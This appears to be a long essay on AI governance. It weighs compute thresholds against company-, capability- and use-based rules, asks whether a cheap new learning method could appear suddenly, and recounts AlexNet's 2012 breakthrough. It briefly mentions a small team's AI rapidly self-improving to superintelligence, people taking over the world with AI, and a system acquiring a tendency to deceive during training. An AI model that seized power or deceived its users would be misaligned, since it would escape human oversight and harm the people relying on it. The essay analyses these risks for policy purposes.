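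The proof matters most for another objection, that LLMs will find the new approach before people do. Byrnes replied in 2025 that he expected LLMs to remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming software, and that he thought imitation would limit them to roughly what people already know. Some of his readers shared his low opinion of LLMs' mathematics. One complained that o3, then a leading OpenAI model, failed more than 95% of the time when asked for a non-trivial proof. But another had noticed a way past the limit of imitation. LLMs can also train by trial and error on problems where a checker such as Lean confirms success, so nobody has to know the answer beforehand.

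In mathematics, at least, LLMs have now gone beyond what people knew. It is less clear how much they did alone. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Riemann result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. By Alpöge's own account, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Either way, the model did more than a search engine does, so Byrnes's first reply is much weaker than when he wrote it.

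Designing a learning algorithm differs from proving a theorem because no program can certify that a new algorithm will become intelligent. An LLM would have to train small versions and see how they score. If the new method needs as little compute as Byrnes says, an LLM could run thousands of these trials. If he is also right that the method shows almost nothing until it is nearly complete, the scores would give the LLM little guidance. His prediction that people will find the method before LLMs do depends heavily on this second claim.

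His other reply was that it hardly matters who makes the discovery, since the danger begins afterwards, but it matters a lot for oversight. If LLMs make the discovery, it will probably happen first at the companies with the best LLMs, which regulators already watch. But a cheap method would soon spread beyond those companies unless they kept it secret.

### The small group in the basement

Byrnes is reviving an older prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry, and he debated the point with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. In the scenario, which people came to call "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team's program starts improving its own code and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or months.

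Christiano later cited the prediction as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's judgement. He wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar affairs and that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had at the time of the debate. The prediction has failed as a forecast of the AI that exists in 2026, since the most capable systems come from some of the best-funded companies in the world. Byrnes says it has not yet been properly tested, because he does not count LLMs as AGI. He wants to see an AI start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Several readers objected that almost no human could meet that standard.

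Byrnes also proposes a different mechanism. Yudkowsky gave great weight to AI that is good at AI research. Byrnes thinks that by the time a system is that good, the decisive step has already happened, because the same ability would make it good at everything else. Evidence that self-improvement is slow therefore wouldn't refute his view. His view would be much less plausible if LLMs met his standard for AGI, or if a brain-like method began to earn money and then improved gradually over many years.

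### Restricting research as well as hardware

If a small group could train a dangerous system on ordinary chips, controlling the chips would not be enough. Governments would also have to stop people from discovering or spreading the method. The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft international agreement published in November 2025 by the technical governance team at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely.

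The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could track the chips and check their use. People could keep using existing AI systems. The draft would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, such as work on better training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on methods for spreading a training run across many scattered computers.

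The chip limit works well against LLMs, because sixteen H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same chips would reach Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP in five weeks, and the ten chips he has in mind would not have to be declared. Nearly all the protection against his scenario would have to come from the ban on research.

That ban is also much harder to verify. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and its owner has to buy chips from a handful of suppliers, while a researcher with an idea needs only a laptop. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, and inspections when one government suspects another. These measures might work on the few thousand specialists at leading laboratories, but they would be far less effective against someone nobody was watching. The MIRI team accepts that new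 development methods could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

Byrnes shares the fear behind the proposal but thinks this part of it is close to hopeless. He writes that regulating people who play with small models and publish papers is "a hell of an ask", and so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He recalls that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, which spread anyway, and that a court found the controls unconstitutional. A ban would also block much harmless work, because an algorithm that makes dangerous AI cheaper usually makes useful AI cheaper too, including models for medicine or education. Officials would also have to decide which ideas scientists may publish.

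Whether those drawbacks are acceptable depends largely on how likely a new approach is to be cheap and arrive suddenly. Byrnes prefers to prepare technically, by studying how to make brain-like AI safe while it still looks irrelevant. That work would be useful even if the new approach needed a large cluster, and it doesn't require anyone to identify in advance which small group will develop it.

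## The view that oversight should not rest on compute

Byrnes thinks compute thresholds will fail because of an algorithm that nobody has found yet. Other critics think compute is already the wrong thing to measure, and would be even if LLMs stayed dominant for decades. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells LLMs.

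### A loose and changing link

Much of her evidence concerns small models that have caught up with large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% over about two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. Hooker credits cleaner data, extra training on instructions and human preferences, and training on the output of stronger models. These techniques improve a model while adding little to its training compute.

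Her comparisons use parameter counts, but the thresholds are set in operations. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, so an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22 times as much text. The leaderboard therefore shows that model size is a poor guide to ability, but it is weaker evidence that compute is. The estimate that better algorithms effectively double compute every nine months supports her view more directly.

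Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold belongs. To justify 10^25 FLOP over 10^24, a regulator would need to know roughly when dangerous abilities appear. Scaling laws are little help because they predict a model's error rather than its abilities, and because researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other practical abilities improve erratically. She found no explanation in any policy for the number chosen.

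A new architecture could change the relationship altogether and, in her words, "render any compute threshold that is set irrelevant". She thinks forecasts based on pre-2012 systems would have failed once deep networks arrived, and she expects the next large gain in efficiency to need another new design. Her view is close to Byrnes's, although she doesn't predict a sudden jump.

Separate thresholds for separate fields have problems too. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the Biden order's limit for biological models sixfold but was not clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided that limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

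Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year, auditors would examine the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combines compute with tests of general ability and of specific dangers. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. A relative threshold for AI models would keep up with progress without new legislation. But the ranking would depend on annual reports, so governments would first have to decide which developers must report.

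### When models began to reason for longer

Two months after Hooker's essay, OpenAI released o1, an LLM trained by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Its scores improved with more of this training and with more computation per answer (inference compute). Legal thresholds count only the computation used in training.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough formula for the trade between the two. It uses orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and starts from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

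effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Take a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If its users multiply inference compute by 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, the formula gives:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would then perform like one pretrained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and American thresholds. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, adds that many ways of using extra inference eventually stop helping, and that the gains are largest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The user also pays for the extra computation each time they use the model. A developer who trained a model cheaply might be able to run only a few copies at full strength.

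In September 2024, the month o1 was released, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) judge in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a smaller version of o1 that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, had concluded in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the bill was "becoming outdated before it even became law".

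In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains what regulators lose when developers shift from scaling pretraining to other methods. Pretraining needed scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so officials could see which companies were scaling up. They could use scaling laws to predict roughly what the next model would be like, and only a few companies could afford to compete. Caputo defines the "pretraining frontier" as the level of ability that developers can reach by scaling pretraining alone. Once many developers have reached it, they compete by other means. More companies then matter, and regulators can infer less about a model from the size of its training run.

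For the largest models, the thresholds have worked better than these critics feared. By late 2026, leading models were associated with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to remarks by David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is well above every legal threshold and about 50 times GPT-4's total. Ord had thought pretraining might have stopped growing at about the size of GPT-4. The weakness o1 exposed now mainly affects smaller models.

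Reasoning models came from within the dominant research approach. OpenAI, one of the most closely watched companies in the world, built the method on an LLM and announced it publicly, and Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon did the same. The episode shows that a measure can lose much of its value before a bill that relies on it becomes law, but not that an outsider could match the leaders without a large pretrained model to start from. Officials who already dealt with OpenAI could ask about o1 regardless of its training compute, but they would have no such contact with an unknown laboratory.

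### Gains from outside the model

Longer reasoning is one of several ways to get more out of a model after its main training. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these "non-model gains". The term also covers gains from tools and surrounding software, and from restricted assets such as classified data. They cite an open model with 4 billion parameters that matched o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, by using inference compute in a new way. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected an LLM to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first LLM agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Research cited in *Position* found that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

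A developer can therefore test a model carefully before release and still miss what others will do with it. Because the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is increasingly hard to find, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone could get out of the model with given resources and time. Continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing after release, would make early tests even less useful. Most current LLMs don't learn this way, because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills, but Byrnes expects his brain-like system to do so from the start.

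One objection is that the base model still limits what tools and longer reasoning can achieve. Big Sleep, like many of the best examples, relied on a leading model or one close to it. Goemans and colleagues accept this but argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the leading models stay ahead. They want to add to the rules on models, which they expect to remain useful.

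### Rules for companies

To compare the proposed alternatives, suppose ten researchers have a new learning method and a budget of $10 million a year. They train a system with 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The computing costs about $7,000 at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume. The system is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out that a developer below the EU threshold decides for itself whether its model is safe to release, unless the scientific panel intervenes.

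Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators would set the threshold, and officials would check each company's spending against it. Only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, so the law would burden few companies. If a company split its spending among subsidiaries, regulators could add it up, as they already do in banking.

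Part of the case is economic. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that companies generally want to grow but treat compute as a cost to cut. A compute threshold gives them another reason to cut it, but they can't easily shrink their whole research budget and stay among the leaders.

Company-based rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a powerful algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can provide dangerous biological information. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer might have to report regularly on new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or uses, so nobody would need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

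The duties could range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power stations. Who would set them is also undecided. Lawfare describes one option under consideration in the US executive branch, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. It would enforce the rules itself, and developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture it.

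The ten-person laboratory spends $10 million, which is 1% of the sample law's $1 billion threshold, so it is exempt. Lowering the threshold to $10 million would cover the laboratory, but also many harmless start-ups. Company-based rules can also miss firms that a compute threshold would cover. A small firm that rented chips for a single 10^25 FLOP run, at about $7 million, would cross the EU's compute threshold but fall far below $1 billion in spending.

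Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for that case. Regulators would have to learn of the laboratory some other way, such as through a published result, a worried employee or an offer from a larger company. Company-based rules would apply to the new system only if a covered company bought the laboratory, and that company would then have to include the system in its reports.

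### Rules for tested capabilities

A regulator could instead look directly at what a system can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect guide to risk but a closer one than compute. It recommends using capability tests to inform decisions such as whether a company may release a model, and never basing such a decision on compute alone.

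This approach would suit the laboratory's system best, provided somebody tested the system. A test of how many software flaws a system can find doesn't depend on its algorithm, although existing tests may not work well on unfamiliar systems. The general definition might still leave out the laboratory's system, because a system that does one thing very well can score badly on a broad set of benchmarks. Legislators would need a separate list of dangerous abilities, and an expert body would have to set a threshold for each.

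Testing also costs money. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a light audit might give up on launching products. Caputo's suggestions include free evaluations, which would remove most of that expense. But the ten researchers would still have to come forward. If they saw their work as basic research on learning, they might never think to test it for hacking ability.

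Ball and Ramakrishnan see incentives as a more serious problem. If developers take on expensive duties when they discover a dangerous ability, they have a reason not to look for one. Some dangerous tendencies may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want the law's coverage to depend on the answers to these questions, because they want the law to help answer them.

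Governments can also act case by case. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". This discretion lets officials respond to an unfamiliar danger without waiting for a new law. But developers can't tell what standard they have to meet, and officials can block only the models they know about.

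### Rules for uses

Other laws impose duties based on how people use AI, as the EU's do for hiring and law enforcement. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have gone further by requiring developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI decision that materially affects someone's access to work, banking, healthcare or other services. Each industry's regulators can do much of this work because they already know the businesses. Koonin (2026), at the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating domestic applications is broadly feasible but regulating the development of frontier systems is much harder, partly because governments can't easily verify what developers are doing.

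This approach imposes costs on far more people than the others do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the Texas bill could have required an impact assessment from a business that advertised a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. Better drafting could exclude that example, but foreseeing every important use of a general-purpose system would be harder.

Rules on use have the advantage of applying to a system however it works. A bank that used the laboratory's system to check loan applications would have the same duties as a bank that used an LLM. But while the researchers are still experimenting and have no customers, there is no use to regulate. A criminal who stole the system to break into computers would not file an impact assessment, and an ordinary customer could not detect a tendency to deceive that the system had acquired in training.

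### Preparing for misuse by anyone

Governments can also try to limit the damage from dangerous AI, whoever builds it. Goemans and colleagues cite the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers with robust screening. This makes it harder for someone to turn an AI-designed pathogen into a real one. Against the laboratory's system, the equivalent would be to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and they expect the best AI models to help with the defence.

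This is the only one of the four approaches that could work even if nobody in government knew the laboratory existed. It would also protect against misuse of ordinary LLMs, so the money would not be wasted if no new method appeared. But taxpayers, software companies and infrastructure operators would bear most of the cost, and no single authority could decide how much protection was enough. Defences also have to be built against particular threats. Screening orders for genetic material does not stop a cyberattack, and a system with unfamiliar abilities might cause harm in a way nobody had prepared for.

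### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that each alternative still needs an easy way to decide where to look. Heim and Koessler call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both.

The reply is strong against a plan to test everything. It is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a company's spending is also an easy filter to apply. They also accept that a law could combine spending with compute. Use-based rules and resilience avoid part of the problem because they don't require officials to find the developer first.

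*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends compute as a basis for oversight. But the strong correlation it finds between compute and capabilities is "for a given type of AI model". The ten-person laboratory's method is a different type, so the correlation may not hold for it.

Political pressure in the United States, as in Europe, mostly reflects concern that thresholds will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. On 30 November 2026, Sacks objected that a proposed American safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric a threshold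 uses as well as update its value.

A filter would have to respond to results to catch the laboratory. Monitoring the cloud companies that run AI systems would probably not be enough. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But the ratings cover major commercial providers, and the laboratory could run its system on its own chips. Even if it rented chips, it would be such a small user that it would hardly stand out.

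Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch benchmark rankings, research papers and code-sharing sites for new ways to strengthen their models. A public body could watch the same sources for unfamiliar methods and offer to test any system that performed far better than expected for its compute. This would cost little and wouldn't burden thousands of start-ups. But it would work only if the ten researchers published their results or someone who knew about their work reported it.

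## Deep learning's return in 2012

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, brought neural networks back into favour by winning the 2012 ImageNet contest. They did not work in secret. Researchers had been publishing on their method for decades, and anyone could buy the graphics cards they used. The win mainly shocked specialists in computer vision, nearly all of whom were using other methods. Other neural-network researchers had less reason to be surprised, because networks of the same kind had won smaller contests the year before.

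### How a network learns

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the answer on. In an image network, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a network should change to reduce an error. Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. For an input of 1 it gives 6, but the right answer is 5. A small increase in the first weight would raise the output by three times as much, because the result is then multiplied by 3. A small increase in the second would raise the output by twice as much, because it multiplies a 2. Both weights should therefore fall, the first a little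 more than the second. Changing them to 1.97 and 2.98 lowers the output to about 5.87. Training a large network repeats this step over a huge number of examples, with millions of weights.

### Out of favour twice

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine from 1958, had a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks cannot learn some basic rules, such as "one or the other, but not both". Extra layers remove this limitation, but few people then knew how to train them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, to 1963. Others reinvented it twice before it became well known in the 1980s.

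Money and teaching went to symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to follow. As Hooker describes, AI students had to master Lisp or Prolog, two languages suited to such programs, until the mid-1990s. Most specialised AI computers built in the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, also favoured logic programs and ran neural networks badly. Symbolic and neural network researchers had little to do with each other. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped which authors were cited together in 27,656 AI publications and found that the 100 most cited fell into two tight clusters.

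Neural networks recovered in the late 1980s, and banks used one called LeNet to read the digits on cheques. Neural networks then lost ground again, this time to other machine learning methods, mainly the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. Unlike a network's training, an SVM's training is guaranteed to find the best boundary. *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Robot Vision* (2018) lists further reasons for the decline: computers were slow, deep networks were hard to train, and a theorem showed that a shallow network can approximate any function, which made depth look unnecessary.

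The best evidence of neglect comes from the field's main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems. In 2000 its organisers pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and papers about SVMs more likely, according to *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003). The correlation doesn't prove that reviewers were unfair, since the neural-network papers may have been worse. But on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft trained misread 0.4% of the images, against 0.6% for the best SVM in their comparison. For this task at least, researchers were abandoning the more accurate method. Simard and his colleagues blamed this on a belief that training a network required "arcane black magic".

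### The recipe in computer vision

By 2010 the best image-recognition systems worked in separate stages. First, a program measured features that people had designed. The most popular, SIFT, describes a small patch of a picture by the directions in which its brightness changes. A second program combined the measurements from all the patches into one long list of numbers, and a classifier, usually an SVM, learned which lists went with which label. Only the classifier learned from labelled pictures. If the hand-designed features missed something important, the classifier could not recover it.

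The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, let researchers compare such systems on a large scale. Every team received about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A system could give five labels for each test picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports that the 2010 and 2011 winners both combined hand-designed features with SVMs and had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%.

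### The early signs

One sign of a possible revival was in Canada, where Hinton began leading a programme on neural computation at CIFAR, a research institute, in 2004. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among the programme's members. CIFAR's own account, *our story*, gives the programme much of the credit for modern AI. At the time, an outside observer could have concluded only that a small group was still committed to neural networks and had found funding.

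Results in speech followed in 2009, when Hinton and two of his students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, reported that a deep network recognised the basic sounds of English better than established methods on a standard test. Microsoft also applied deep networks to speech recognition, a hard commercial problem, and *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey of the field, dates the company's breakthrough to 2011.

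The most relevant sign came from a group in Switzerland that included Dan Cireşan and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They trained convolutional networks, a design for images that dates back to the 1980s, on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video game graphics. In 2011 they won a contest to recognise traffic signs. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) reports that their system made half as many errors as people and a sixth as many as the best entry that did not use a neural network. It also reports that his team won eight international contests between 2009 and 2012.

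*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported the traffic-sign result and record results on several other image tests in February 2012, seven months before the ImageNet result. LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng (then at Stanford) ran a summer school on deep learning in Los Angeles that year.

A vision researcher who knew all this still had reason for doubt. The traffic-sign pictures measured only 48 by 48 pixels, and the signs came from a small, standardised set. ImageNet pictures showed subjects as varied as leopards and strawberries, and Toronto's system processed them at 256 by 256, about 28 times as many pixels. Nobody had shown that the method would work on pictures that large.

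The amount of warning depended on which sign counts as the first. LeCun trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989, 23 years before the surprise. The speech results came three years before it, and the traffic-sign contest about thirteen months before. The traffic-sign contest is the most useful sign to somebody watching for a shift, because by then the method was beating its rivals on images by a wide margin. This fits Christiano's expectation that weaker versions of a powerful system come first, though here they appeared in contests that most of the field did not follow.

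### The winning network

Toronto's entry, now called AlexNet after Krizhevsky, has eight layers with adjustable weights. The first five are convolutional, meaning each unit takes input from a small patch and units across the picture share the same weights. The network can therefore detect a pattern anywhere once it has learned to detect it in one corner. In the last three layers, every unit connects to all the units in the layer before, and the final layer outputs 1,000 scores. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

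A network with so many weights can memorise its training pictures. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton prevented this by cropping and mirroring the pictures, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048. They also used dropout, a new technique from their own group, which switches off each unit in certain layers half of the time during training so that it can't rely on particular other units. To speed up training, they had each unit replace negative totals with zero, where older networks used a smooth curve. A smaller test network with this change reached the same accuracy on its training pictures six times faster than one with a smooth curve.

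The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky split it across two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each. Training took five to six days and ninety passes through the images, and used a tiny fraction of the compute specified by any of today's legal thresholds.

Accounts of the contest give Toronto's error as either 15.3% or 16.4%, and both are correct. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered it to 16.4%. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two more networks that it had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories. The 16.4% figure is therefore a fairer comparison with teams that used only the contest's data. The reported training time of "under a week on two gaming cards" is for a single network. Training five one after another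 on the same cards would have taken about four weeks, which was still well within a university's means.

The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. The next two teams were at 27.0% and 27.1%, so Toronto was almost ten points ahead of a tight cluster of established groups. Just one of Toronto's networks would have won by eight points. Krizhevsky and colleagues also reached 17.0% on the 2010 contest's pictures, when the best published result was 25.7%, so an unusually easy set of test pictures can't explain the gap.

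### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, compared Toronto's result with the contest's earlier trend. In AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the jump equals three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on how one counts errors. The group's rule, from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is:

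discontinuity = (progress since the last result ÷ earlier progress per year) − years elapsed

The winning error in the ImageNet competition fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, then by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012, using the 16.4% figure for 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so the result came 2.9 years early.

This treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain, which is unlikely. Going from 50% to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the sum in two other ways. A logarithm counts equal proportional cuts in error as equal progress. The reciprocal of the error rate gives the number of pictures a system labels for each mistake, which rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012. The rule then gives these figures:

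| Measure of progress | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Years of progress | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of error rate | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All three methods rely on a trend drawn from two data points. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the first method would have put Toronto nearly eight years ahead of the trend. If it had been 24.0%, the lead would have been less than one year. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous", and none of its figures reaches the ten years it requires for a substantial discontinuity.

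A longer record might have made the jump look bigger. The best 2012 system built on the established approach did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which suggests that the approach was running out of improvements. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots results for object detection, a related task, and shows years of almost no progress before 2012 or 2013.

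The winning error rates after 2012 matter at least as much as the jump that year. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the rates for 2015 and 2017.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
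| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

In 2012, the Toronto team's AlexNet cut the previous year's error by a factor of about 1.6. The winners in 2014 and 2015 cut the previous year's error by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. AlexNet was the start of a faster trend, and anyone who expected the old pace to resume would have kept being surprised.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error of 19% for five people it tested without training. In 2012, AlexNet became the first contest entry to do better. A trained annotator had an error rate of about 5%, which a network beat in 2015. Five people is a small sample, but computers had taken at least 14 years to reach the untrained level and took only three more to reach the trained one.

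### A switch within a year

The trend is short and there are no forecasts from the contest to check, so the best evidence that vision researchers were surprised is their behavior. In 2012 only one or two entries used deep learning, by Entropic Thoughts' count. In 2013 the great majority did, and in 2014 almost all. People who had expected neural networks to win would have been using them already. Interest in the contest also grew, with 24 teams taking part in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

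The established groups mostly switched to neural networks and kept competing. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, which came third in 2012 with SIFT features, entered a convolutional network the next year and finished just behind Google in 2014 with an error of 7.3%. The University of Amsterdam also adopted networks, though it won the 2013 object detection contest mainly with hand-designed features, using a network to adjust the scores.

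Newcomers did well too, partly because Krizhevsky had published his code. Andrew Howard, who entered under the name of his own consulting firm, had an error rate of 13.6% in 2013, better than Toronto's winning score in 2012. The 2013 winner, Clarifai, listed a single contributor, Matthew Zeiler. Anyone who wanted to control access to this capability would have had about a year.

The news also spread quickly outside the field. On 23 November 2012, less than two months after the contest, The New York Times ran a front-page article on deep learning, as IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) noted. Google bought the Toronto team's newly formed company in March 2013, and its own researchers won the contest in 2014, about two years after the Toronto team's result. These events support the view that large companies will take over an outsider's method and develop it fastest.

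ImageNet also changed how researchers decide which method is better. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that a type of model becomes dominant together with the tests that suit it. Deep networks do best with large amounts of data and computing power, while SVMs and some other methods often do better with little data. Before ImageNet, most labelled image sets contained only tens of thousands of pictures. It was reasonable to judge networks on those sets, but networks had little advantage on them. Once researchers were working with a million pictures, the success of networks attracted more resources. Google and Facebook released free software for building networks, and Nvidia designed chips for them, so a rival method had to catch up on tools as well as accuracy.

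Dotan and Milli are right that this process reinforces itself, but it can't explain the 2012 result. The organisers had set the test before deep learning took over, and the groups that did best on it in the first two years used hand-designed features.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker attributes the long neglect of neural networks mainly to the hardware researchers had. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Most of the parts of a modern network existed by 1989, but an ordinary processor executes instructions largely one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel from memory. A neural network needs enormous numbers of independent multiplications, and a GPU can do many of these at once. Chip companies had developed GPUs for graphics and games,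 so it was luck that they also suited neural networks.

Much about AlexNet supports Hooker's argument. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that large convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply to high-resolution images, and that the memory on their graphics cards limited the network's size. Hooker also compares two systems that learned to recognise cats. Google's used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and another team's did the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs. Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), describes convolutional networks on GPUs as a breakthrough in efficient coding rather than in science.

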